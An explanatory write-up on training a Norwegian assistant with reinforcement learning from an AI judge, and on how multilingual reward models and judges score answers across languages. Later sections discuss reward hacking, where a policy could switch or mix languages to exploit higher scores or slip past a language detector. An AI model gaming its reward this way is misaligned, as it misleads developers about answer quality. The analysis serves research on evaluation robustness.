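Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo used direct AI feedback to train an assistant in Norwegian Bokmål, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their main concern was fluency, which means that text reads as though a native speaker wrote it, whether or not it is true. Norwegian suited the experiment because good pretrained language models already existed for it, but nobody had written an instruction dataset in it. The method's one rule is never to train the model on unnatural text, which in practice rules out translated answers.

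### Three stages

The first stage is pretraining on Norwegian. The group started from Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model with 12 billion parameters. According to the *NorMistral-11b-warm* model card from the university's Language Technology Group, they continued its pretraining on 250 billion words and word-parts of Scandinavian, Sámi and English text and program code. They went through the openly available Norwegian texts four times. The model has to learn fluent Norwegian at this stage because no later stage teaches it directly.

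The second stage teaches the model to answer requests. It is a single pass through 1,000 carefully chosen English conversations, or 31 updates. The researchers kept it short so that the model wouldn't forget its Norwegian. Even so, the training caused the model to reply in English when they asked it in Norwegian to describe Eurovision.

In the third stage, the model learns by reinforcement learning from its own Norwegian answers. Each training step works as follows:

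1. Take 128 prompts from No Robots, a collection of English requests with human-written answers, and use machine translations of the prompts.
2. Have the policy write eight answers to each prompt, or 1,024 in all.
3. Show the judge the Norwegian conversation, one of the answers and the human-written English answer, and ask for an evaluation and a score from 1 to 10.
4. Convert the eight scores for each prompt into advantages, which show how much better or worse each answer is than the others.
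5. Make the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

In the main experiment, the judge was Mistral's instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo. The researchers chose it because it writes rather poor Norwegian, so the policy couldn't have acquired its fluency from the judge. The judge's instructions cover correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, and cap the score of any English answer to a Norwegian request at 2. Fluency is not a separate criterion, but the instructions do include readability, so the scores may contain a weak signal about fluency.

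The English reference answers make the judge's task easier. The method needs no Norwegian answers, but it uses thousands of English ones that people wrote. Samuel and colleagues did not test how well the judge does without the English answers.

### From scores to advantages

If r₁ to r₈ are the scores for one prompt, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores).

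Suppose the judge gives the scores in the top row:

| Score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score minus mean | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Advantage | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The eight scores add up to 40, so the mean is 5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 32, and their average is 4, so the standard deviation is 2. (Some programs divide by seven instead of eight, which gives 2.14.) The update pushes up the probability of the words in the last answer twice as strongly as in the answer before it, and the two answers that scored 5 have no effect. If the answer that scored 2 was in English, the update also makes English replies less likely.

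Adding 3 to all eight scores, or doubling them all, would leave every advantage unchanged. So it doesn't matter whether the judge is more lenient in Norwegian than in English, or on poems than on tax questions. As in a Bradley-Terry model, only differences between answers to the same prompt count.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are nearly equal. If seven answers score 6 and one scores 7, the mean is 6.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the best answer gets an advantage of 2.6. That is more than the answer with a score of 9 received above, although a one-point difference could easily be due to randomness in the judge's sampling. If all eight scores are equal, the prompt provides no information about which answer is better.

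The update averages the contributions of all the words in the eight answers. Dividing each answer's contribution by its own length instead would weaken the penalty on each word of a long, bad answer, which would encourage the policy to make bad answers longer.

A penalty with a weight of 0.01 also discourages the policy from drifting away from the model that entered this stage. The usual estimate of the drift uses only the words that the policy wrote, but Samuel and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next word. For example, suppose the starting model gives "en" and "et" 50% each, and the policy now gives them 40% and 60%. The true divergence at that point is 0.020, but the usual estimate is −0.22 if the policy writes "en" and 0.18 if it writes "et". Averaging over both words, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives the exact value with almost no extra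 computation.

### The native speakers' verdict

The main experiment compared this model with the judge itself and with a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means training it to reproduce given answers. The fine-tuned model started from the same model after the English stage. The answers it was trained on came from No Robots, translated into Norwegian by a 72-billion-parameter translation model.

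Five master's students, all native speakers, compared the models' answers to 100 prompts that Norwegians had written. Each student judged three pairs of answers per prompt, 300 in total, which took 15 to 20 hours. They first practised on ten examples and discussed their disagreements. They were told to ignore accuracy and helpfulness and look for problems such as agreement errors, awkward word order and literal translations from English.

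A model got one point if more annotators preferred its answer and half a point for a tie. The reinforcement-learning model won 67.5% of the points against the model trained on translations and 91.8% against the judge. The translation-trained model won 87.5% against the judge.

The 67.5% score matters most because those two models had the same Norwegian pretraining. About a third of their pairs were ties, so the reinforcement-learning model must have won about 51 of the 100 comparisons and lost about 16. The 95% interval for its score runs from roughly 60% to 75%, so the advantage is real. But both models usually wrote good Norwegian, and the difference came mostly from occasional traces of translationese.

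The margin over the judge may partly reflect answers in the wrong language, which the annotators were told to mark down. For instance, Mistral Nemo answered the Eurovision request in Danish, which was reasonable because the request reads the same in Norwegian and Danish.

### A Bradley-Terry model of fluency

Hiring annotators for every further experiment would have cost too much, so Samuel and colleagues trained a model to score fluency. It is a Bradley-Terry reward model, built on the same Norwegian base model as the policy. Its training pairs came from two sources, and nobody had to state a preference for either:

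- **Learners' essays.** An existing corpus contains essays by learners of Norwegian with corrections. The corrected sentence counts as preferred and the original as rejected.
- **Round-trip translation.** One program translates a clean Norwegian sentence into English and another translates it back. The original sentence counts as preferred and the result of the round trip as rejected.

The essays supply the kind of pair missing from the earlier inflection example, and the round-trip translations supply similar pairs for translationese. People still had to correct the essays, but they did so for another purpose.

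When the annotators agreed on a winner, the scorer chose the same answer in 85.5% of cases. Excluding ties, an individual annotator agreed with the consensus in 83.2% of cases. The scorer's average scores can also be checked against the human results by converting each score gap into a predicted preference with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the table.

| Comparison | Score gap | Predicted preference | Human result |
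| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning against translated answers | 0.53 | 63% | 67.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against the judge | 1.71 | 85% | 91.8% |
| Translated answers against the judge | 1.18 | 76% | 87.5% |

The scorer gets the order right and the sizes roughly right, which is impressive for a model trained on single sentences and their corrections. But two thirds of the human comparisons involved the judge, whose Norwegian was much worse, so the 85.5% may overstate how well the scorer separates two fluent models. The scorer also shares its base model with the policies and might favour text to which that base model assigns high probability.

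The researchers used the scorer only for evaluation. An obvious next step would be to make it part of the reward, but the policy could then learn to exploit the scorer's errors, and the scorer would no longer be an independent measure. The method is also hard to extend to helpfulness, because there is no equally simple way to make a helpful answer unhelpful without changing anything else.

### Eight judges

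Samuel and colleagues trained a policy with each of eight judges to check that the main result wasn't specific to one. The table lists the judges from least to most fluent, with each judge's accuracy on Norwegian reading questions and its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Norwegian writing tasks, as decided by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Judge | Judge's fluency | Policy's fluency | Reading | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
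| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 29.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 57.7 |

The correlation between the judge's fluency and the policy's is 0.067, but with only eight judges, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. The ranges are better evidence that the judge's fluency has at most a small effect. The judges' fluency runs from 39.0 to 84.2, while all the policies fall between 92.1 and 94.2.

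The researchers also see no clear relation between the policy's fluency and the judge's other two scores, for reading and writing. The figures in the table support this for reading, where the correlation is 0.28. But the correlation for writing is 0.77, which would be unusual by chance with eight judges, so judges that write better Norwegian answers may produce slightly more fluent policies. The difference is at most two points, so it hardly affects the practical conclusion.

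All eight judges answered at least 86% of the reading questions correctly. The experiment therefore supports using a judge that reads Norwegian well but writes it badly. It can't show how much understanding is enough, because it included no judge with poor understanding.

### What translated answers do to a model

Further experiments used the fluency scorer to measure how much translated text it takes to harm fluency. With Mistral Large as the judge, the policy's fluency started at 87.5%, rose to about 93% within 50 steps and stayed there for the rest of the roughly 500-step run. The starting score was low because of replies in English rather than bad Norwegian. Supervised training on translated answers lowered fluency from the same starting point, even though the model soon replied consistently in Norwegian.

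The model's descriptions of Eurovision show what the scorer was detecting. After two passes through the translated data, one began "Først arrangert i 1956, er Eurovision Song Contest", which copies the English construction "First held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is". After four passes, another used "på en natt i mai" for "on one night in May", where Norwegian would omit "på".

The researchers also varied the short second stage and then ran the same reinforcement learning:

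| Conversations in the second stage | Final fluency |
| --- | --- |
| English, one pass | 94.2% |
| English, two passes | 93.2% |
| English, four passes | 92.8% |
| The same conversations in translation, one pass | 91.0% |

A thousand translated conversations thus lowered the score by 3.2 points, about half the gap between the two Norwegian models in the human test. Later reinforcement learning didn't reverse the drop. A better translator makes it smaller. Fine-tuning on translations from five different systems gave fluency scores from 68.2% with the smallest system to 85.7% with the largest, but even the highest score is well below what reinforcement learning achieved with any judge.

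Research on Swedish suggests the same. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, tested models on pairs of sentences and recorded how often they gave the better sentence a higher average probability per token. Some pairs contrasted a literal translation from English with natural Swedish, such as "Låt oss ta en titt" and "Kom så kollar vi" for "let us take a look". The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which AI Sweden had further pretrained on Scandinavian text, before and after fine-tuning on machine-translated instructions.

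| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Swedish against translationese | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Idioms | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Idioms without an English or German counterpart | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Word choice in learners' sentences | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Deleted or swapped words | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The model kept almost all of its grammar, but its preference for natural phrasing fell by 22 points, most of the way to chance. The translationese test has only 134 pairs for this model, but a drop that size is too large to be noise. Two models with 135 million parameters fell to chance, 50%. For those models, Kunz had asked the translation model for natural, idiomatic Swedish and found little obvious translationese in a sample of the translations. The loss came early in fine-tuning, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it.

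These experiments had no comparison model fine-tuned on instructions written in Swedish. Kunz acknowledges that the formal style of the instructions may account for part of the loss, because many of the natural alternatives are colloquial. The Norwegian experiment used the same 1,000 conversations in English and in translation, and the translated version did more damage, so the style of the conversations can't explain the whole effect.

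The Swedish results also show that the pretraining stage has to be long, because a model can write correct sentences in a language long before it writes natural ones. The Llama model had over 95% of its final accuracy on most grammar tests before its Scandinavian pretraining began, but it took 5,325 of 18,833 training steps to reach that level on translationese.

### Why a model's own answers are safer

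Samuel and colleagues hypothesise that fluency survives because the policy trains only on text it would have written anyway. The arithmetic of the updates supports this. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the policy gives a literal translation a probability p of 0.1%. The model computes each probability from a raw score called a logit. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer that contains the literal phrase raises its logit in proportion to

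1 − p = 0.999.

The push is strongest exactly where the translation departs from what the model would have written. In reinforcement learning, the expected push on the same logit is proportional to

p(A − Ā),

where A is the average advantage of answers that use the phrase and Ā is the average over all answers. Even if the judge likes the phrase so much that A − Ā is 2, the result is only 0.002, about 500 times smaller. The policy almost never writes the phrase, so the judge almost never gets a chance to reward it.

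By the same calculation, this protection fails when the policy already uses an unnatural phrase often. If it uses the phrase 30% of the time, the push is 0.6, and a judge that scores the phrase highly can make it the policy's usual choice. The policy also can't learn a natural expression that it never produces, which may be why reinforcement learning didn't undo the harm from translated conversations.

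The main experiment can't confirm the hypothesis by itself, because the two Norwegian models differed both in whose answers they learned from and in how they learned. CroCo, which makes preference pairs from a model's own answers, comes closer to separating these two differences. Zhang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on translated answers and on each model's own best-scoring answers. The table shows the change in average score on language and knowledge tests after training on several languages at once, none of them Norwegian.

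| Training | Danish, 9B model | Norwegian, 9B model | Danish, 3B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, translated answers | −8.5 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Supervised, own best answers | +1.3 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| DPO, pairs of own answers | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Switching to training on its own answers was enough to prevent the damage in the larger model, but the smaller one kept its abilities only when it was trained on contrasts between answers. The tests don't measure fluency, but they suggest that both the source of the text and the training method matter. Zhang and colleagues also found that generating new answers during training was no better than preparing all the pairs in advance, so a developer with a small budget might not need full reinforcement learning.

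Training on text by native writers does not always help either. In the SAGA experiments, which used a grammar parser as the reward, Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Norwegian web text before the main training. The share of outputs with a valid sentence fell from 94.5% to 69.5% or lower. They attribute this to a mismatch between web text and what the parser accepts, so the text may have been natural but full of fragments.

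A policy that learns from its own answers can still exploit its reward, as the Icelandic models trained by reinforcement learning against a parser did. In the Norwegian experiment, the judge's errors could have affected accuracy or helpfulness without lowering fluency.

### Fluency without a test of helpfulness

The annotators judged only fluency. The evidence for helpfulness consists of scores from Llama 3.3 70B on rewriting and summarising tasks, and no Norwegian speakers checked them.

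Results from a later model by the same group, LTG's *normistral-11b-thinking*, suggest that fluency and helpfulness do not always go together. According to its model card, the group first fine-tuned the model on English answers and reasoning from Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model. They then applied the same reinforcement learning, with Mistral Large as the judge and prompts in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, the other written standard of Norwegian. The table gives the model's accuracy at completing Bokmål idioms and its win rates against Llama 3.1 8B in the two writing tasks. The group calls this evaluation preliminary.

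| Model | Idioms | Rewriting | Summarising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NorMistral 11B (thinking) | 55.7% | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.7% | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 22.1% | 77.6% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 12.9% | 42.5% | 39.2% |

The Norwegian model does best on idioms and writes better than Mistral Nemo, but Gemma and Qwen are far ahead in the writing tasks. Their developers, Google and Alibaba, have much greater resources, so the gap may have little to do with the reinforcement learning. The Llama judge might also score natural Norwegian too low. Either way, a developer who wants a useful assistant can't assume that the most fluent model is the best.

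No independent group seems to have repeated the Norwegian experiment or tried it in a language with fewer resources. CroCo and SAGA support the general idea of learning from a model's own answers, but they are not replications because they use different rewards and training methods. Norwegian is also a favourable case because it has a large pretrained model, good translation systems and several judges that can evaluate Norwegian text.

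The experiment also didn't include a Bradley-Terry reward model, whether trained on Norwegian preferences or trained on English ones and reused. It shows that a developer can get fluent Norwegian without preference data in the language, and that translated answers are a poor substitute. It doesn't show whether Norwegian comparisons would have made the answers more accurate, better suited to their readers or more useful. The 300 annotated pairs, which the group has published, can't settle that because the annotators were told to judge only the language.

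## Can reward models and judges tell good answers from bad in lower-resource languages?

A reused reward model or a language-model judge can replace Norwegian comparisons only if it can recognise the better of two Norwegian answers. The eight judges in the Oslo experiment all read Norwegian well, but the reward models that scored Bodo answers did little better than chance. Tests on more languages help show which result developers should expect elsewhere.

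### Translated pairs in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, built a multilingual test that several later studies reuse. They started from RewardBench, the English benchmark of labelled answer pairs, and removed items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They then used Google Translate to translate the prompts and both answers into 23 other languages (apparently counting Chinese twice, for its two scripts). People checked the translations, and the researchers dropped prompts with several errors. This left 2,869 pairs per language, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

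The labels come from the English originals, so the researchers asked native speakers of three languages to choose between the translated answers. The speakers agreed with the original label in 84.1% of the Hindi pairs, 86.7% of the Indonesian pairs and 80.0% of the Spanish pairs. Agreement rose to between 94.2% and 98.0% after refinement, but this included discussing disagreements with the annotators and updating some labels, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. Many of the disagreements concerned safety, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

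Gureja and colleagues tested about two dozen evaluators. Judges scored 3% lower on average in the other languages than in English, and the worst of them scored 6% lower. Trained reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO models scored over 8% lower on average, and the worst scored over 13% lower. The table shows five of the ten best evaluators.

| Evaluator | Type | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Drop from English in chat (points) |
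| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | 76.6% | 74.3% (Korean) | 77.8% (Dutch, Portuguese) | 0.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) | 20.8 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) | 10.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) | 20.4 |

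Gemma and URM are about equally large and have almost the same average, but URM's accuracy varies far more between languages, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that reward training on English pairs ties the score to English features, while a prompted model keeps more of its general reading ability. Judges have weaknesses too, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.6 points in harder chat, where the worse answer is often superficially attractive.

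The evaluators ranked in nearly the same order in English and the other languages (the rank correlation was 0.89). A developer can therefore use English scores to help choose between evaluators, but not to predict how far each one's score will fall in Greek or Hebrew.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the test's translation. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google's translations with those from NLLB, a weaker system, accuracy fell by another 1–3%. Some of the labels may also be wrong after translation, as with the Bodo pairs.

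The translated pairs also show little about whether an evaluator recognises good writing in the target language, because the same system translated both answers. A smaller part of the benchmark comes closer to testing this, with human-rated translations between English and German or Chinese (100 pairs for each direction and level of difficulty). On the easy pairs, GPT-4o chose the better German translation 95% of the time. On the hard pairs, where people had rated the two translations more similarly, it was right only 61% of the time, and the best of the top ten evaluators reached 69%. German is one of the best-resourced languages, so evaluators may have more trouble with such distinctions in lower-resource languages.

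### None of the 23 is truly low-resource

Averaged over all the evaluators, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with a language's resources, which a published scale rates from 0 to 5. But every language in the benchmark except traditional Chinese is rated 3 or above. The trend covers only the upper half of the scale, and extending it to Santali would be guesswork.

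Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, also point out that none of the benchmark's languages counts as low-resource. They added Bengali and Kazakh to the list and built a test for judges that look at both images and text. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers from English. The table gives pairwise accuracy on the larger of the two sets, which has about 1,200 pairs per language.

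| Judge | Average of 25 languages | English | Bengali | Kazakh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.3% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 37.9% |

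GPT-5 lost only about a point between English and Kazakh, and the other judges about two or three. Laskar and colleagues describe some of the cheaper models as strong in English but prone to collapse in other languages. The table doesn't support this for Flash-Lite, which did as badly in English as elsewhere. (Its score can fall below 50% because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as wrong.)

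These results are encouraging for languages like Kazakh, which has its own press, government and Wikipedia. They are less informative about judging ordinary advice, because many of the worse answers describe something that isn't in the image, which a judge can detect with a fairly basic understanding of the text. The labels also come from English, and a person checked only the translations that an automatic measure had flagged, by translating them back.

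### Agreement between languages

Another way to test a judge is to give it the same answer in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue, and together they covered 25 languages. Each judge decided whether an answer was correct and, in a separate run, graded it from 1 to 5.

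They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. Here the raters are the same model working in different languages. If P is the average share of language pairs that give an answer the same verdict, and Pₑ is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated, then

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With two possible verdicts, the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the overall share of answers accepted.

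Fu and Liu put the average kappa at about 0.3, which usually counts as only fair agreement. The individual figures in their results are lower, averaging 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The worst results were in lower-resource languages. For Llama's verdicts on mathematics in English and Telugu, a two-rater version of kappa was 0.002. Neither a larger model nor a specifically multilingual one was reliably more consistent.

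These figures sound worse than they are because the researchers used each dataset's reference answers, which should all be correct. They chose these because they needed answers with exact counterparts in every language. A good judge would accept nearly all the reference answers, so even unrelated verdicts would usually match. Rearranging the formula gives the raw agreement P, shown in the last column.

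| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 0.26 | 73% |
| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa in this table but the highest raw agreement, at 96%. That agreement is weak evidence of good judgement, since a judge that accepted every answer would reach 100%. GPT-4o's 20% disagreement in mathematics is a problem because every answer is supposed to be correct. When its verdicts differ between two languages, at least one is wrong, unless the dataset contains an error.

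Asking for an explanation helped somewhat, raising the kappa of GPT-4o's grades for question answering from 0.25 to 0.32, while more detailed grading rules did not reliably help. Fu and Liu also suggest taking a majority vote among the three open models. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the best single model on dialogue and summaries, but less consistent on the other three tasks. Voting mainly protects a developer who would otherwise have picked the worst model.

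### Agreement with native speakers

A judge could give an answer the same score in 25 languages and be wrong in all of them. If it undervalues plain speech in English, for example, it might do so in every language and still get a perfect kappa across languages. Some differences in score are also correct, since a translated answer may read worse than the original and deserve a lower grade. A reward for Norwegian should therefore be evaluated by how well it agrees with people who read Norwegian.

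Researchers could check more often whether reward models and judges can tell good answers from bad in lower-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use a language model as a judge in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or trusted labels in at least one language, but often not in the language where the judge's accuracy was in doubt. One group built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

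Eight papers reported no such comparison, and three of those covered lower-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. None of the 33 papers included Indigenous languages of the Americas or the Pacific. The review covers one computational linguistics archive up to November 2025, so it may have missed work published elsewhere.

Where researchers did compare judges with people in lower-resource languages, agreement tended to be weaker. According to the review, Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with people when grading single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and when answers involved cultural detail. Hada and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in nine languages. When its scores differed from human scores, they were usually higher, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

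The drop in Bengali does not necessarily conflict with GPT-5's steady accuracy in Bengali on the image test. GPT-5 is a much newer model, and the two studies measured different abilities. The image test measured whether a judge still finds an error that someone identified in English. The other study measured whether a judge agrees with Bengali speakers about Bengali answers, which a judge could do badly even if it did well on the image test.

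### Higher scores for the same answer

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found the same generous scoring in a broader test. They gave four judges and four reward models the same answers in English and the 22 other languages of M-RewardBench. The judges graded from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled the reward models' scores to average them across models.

The table shows eight of the languages. The last column gives the reward models' average pairwise accuracy on chat and safety, calculated from the paper's figures.

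| Language | Judges' average grade | Reward models' average score | Reward models' pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 | 82.9% |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 | 79.5% |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 | 83.6% |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 | 85.6% |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 | 89.5% |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 | 89.1% |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 | 87.5% |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 | 93.8% |

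Zhou and colleagues measured each language's resources by its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The rank correlation between that share and the reward models' scores was −0.81, so answers in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. The relationship was weaker for the judges. Indonesian is an exception, with few web pages and low scores. The evaluators agreed more on which languages scored highest and lowest than on how large the differences were.

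These differences appear when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score, but not in pairwise accuracy, which compares answers only within a language. Zhou and colleagues used each evaluator's median score on a task as the threshold for all languages, then compared the share of answers accepted in each. For reward models, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, and by up to 34 points even among languages with pairwise accuracy above 95%.

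One reward model, for example, scored 23% of safety answers above the acceptance threshold in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, it gave the higher score to the answer that challenged the premise in both languages. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the threshold only in Ukrainian.

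The Bradley-Terry formula can't meaningfully compare those two scores, because comparisons within each language don't determine the offset between languages. If applied anyway, the formula would turn the gap of 8.08 into a meaningless prediction that people prefer the Ukrainian version 99.97% of the time.

The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, with gaps of 14 to 33 points. Both are modest models from 2025, though Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges. The result therefore doesn't show whether the strongest current judges have the same bias.

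### Why the scores are higher

Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. For reward models, they measured uncertainty by adding up the negative log-probabilities that the underlying language model assigned to the answer's tokens. Languages with higher uncertainty got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For two of the judges, they sampled five verdicts on each answer, and languages with more disagreement among the verdicts also got higher scores (correlations of 0.65 and 0.68).

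Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. When Zhou and colleagues predicted scores from surprise, adding the language as a predictor improved the prediction for every reward model. If uncertainty raised scores directly, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language, but in the two chat categories they mostly scored lower. Their measure of surprise is also a sum over tokens, so it grows with the number of tokens a model splits the text into. The average surprise per token was almost the same in all languages.

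The researchers scored only the rejected answer from each pair, so the experiment can't exclude another explanation. Suppose a reward model gives good English answers 2 and bad ones −2, but is less able to tell them apart in Hindi and gives them 1 and −1. The bad answers then score a point higher in Hindi, although the average over good and bad answers is zero in both languages. If only the bad answers were scored, the model would appear to favour Hindi answers in general.

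The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Across the 23 languages, the correlation between the last two columns of the table is −0.71, so the reward models tended to give rejected answers higher scores in the languages where they were worse at recognising the better answer. One reward model's pairwise accuracy fell from 97% in English chat to 56% in Hebrew, and another's fell from 99% to 74%, although Zhou and colleagues describe pairwise accuracy as uniformly high.

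Translation may also have hidden some of the faults that made answers worse in English. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues, who made the dataset, say they used Google Translate and then had people check the results. Scoring the preferred answers as well would show whether all answers score higher in Hindi or only the bad ones.

### When an offset affects training

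Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages, but they did not train one to test this. The discussion below is therefore an inference from the training formulas.

Suppose the evaluator adds the same amount to every answer in a language, and the policy always replies in the language of the prompt. The offset is then a function f(x) of the prompt alone. It cancels when a developer ranks several answers to one prompt, picks the best of them, or converts their scores into advantages as in the Norwegian experiment. Even an algorithm that uses raw scores is safe on average. Policy-gradient methods multiply each answer's score by ∇log π, the direction that makes the answer more probable. The offset's average contribution is

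Σ π(y given x)·f(x)·∇log π(y given x) = f(x)·∇Σ π(y given x) = f(x)·∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers y. The offset can make the updates noisier, but it doesn't push the policy in any direction.

The result changes if the policy can choose the language. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers to an English prompt, giving the four in English 5 and the four in Hindi 5.5. The mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so each Hindi answer has an advantage of 1 and each English answer has an advantage of −1. The entire training signal comes from the half-point offset. If the answers varied in quality, the offset would have a smaller effect, but it would still favour Hindi.

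The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far a reward offset can shift the policy towards the favoured language. At the optimum, an offset of b multiplies the odds of answering in that language by e^(b/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148, so a policy that initially answered in Hindi 0.1% of the time would end up doing so about 13% of the time. With the same b and β = 1, the factor is only 1.65. In practice, the policy also has to produce some Hindi answers during training before the evaluator can reward them.

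A policy might be particularly likely to switch languages early in training, when the Norwegian model still answered some requests in English. If English answers score lower, as they did with the reward models here, the offset would encourage the policy to use Norwegian. The same offset would be a problem for a developer training an English assistant, because it would encourage the assistant to answer in Norwegian.

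Penalising answers in the wrong language, as the Norwegian judge's instructions did, is the obvious safeguard, but an automatic language check can fail on mixed text. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi requests and answers inside English wrappers, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. The evaluator then applied the lower English threshold to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. The researchers wrote these texts themselves, but a policy trained to raise its score might also learn to mix languages.

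An offset can do harm even without switching if a developer uses one threshold for all languages, for example to choose which generated answers to keep as training data. More bad answers would then pass in Greek than in English. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting each language's average score reduced the gap in acceptance by 60.9% on average.

The rest of the gap is more worrying because the effect of language varies between items as well as between languages. An effect that depends only on the prompt still cancels when two answers are compared, but one that differs between answers to the same prompt can reverse their order, so that training rewards the worse answer. The experiment scored only one answer per prompt, so it can't distinguish these cases. Pairwise accuracy is therefore more important than the offset when training on answers in a single language.

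### Evaluators trained on more languages

Researchers have trained some judges specifically for multilingual evaluation. One of them, M-Prometheus, was trained on about 480,000 examples in six languages. In Zhou and colleagues' test, its 14-billion-parameter version had an average pairwise accuracy of 83.1% on chat and safety, the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had no special training as a judge, reached 87.5%.

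M-Prometheus was a good judge for its size, but the extra training did not put its grades on the same scale across languages. Its average grade in ordinary chat ranged from 2.59 in Italian to 3.75 in Hindi, the widest range of the four judges.

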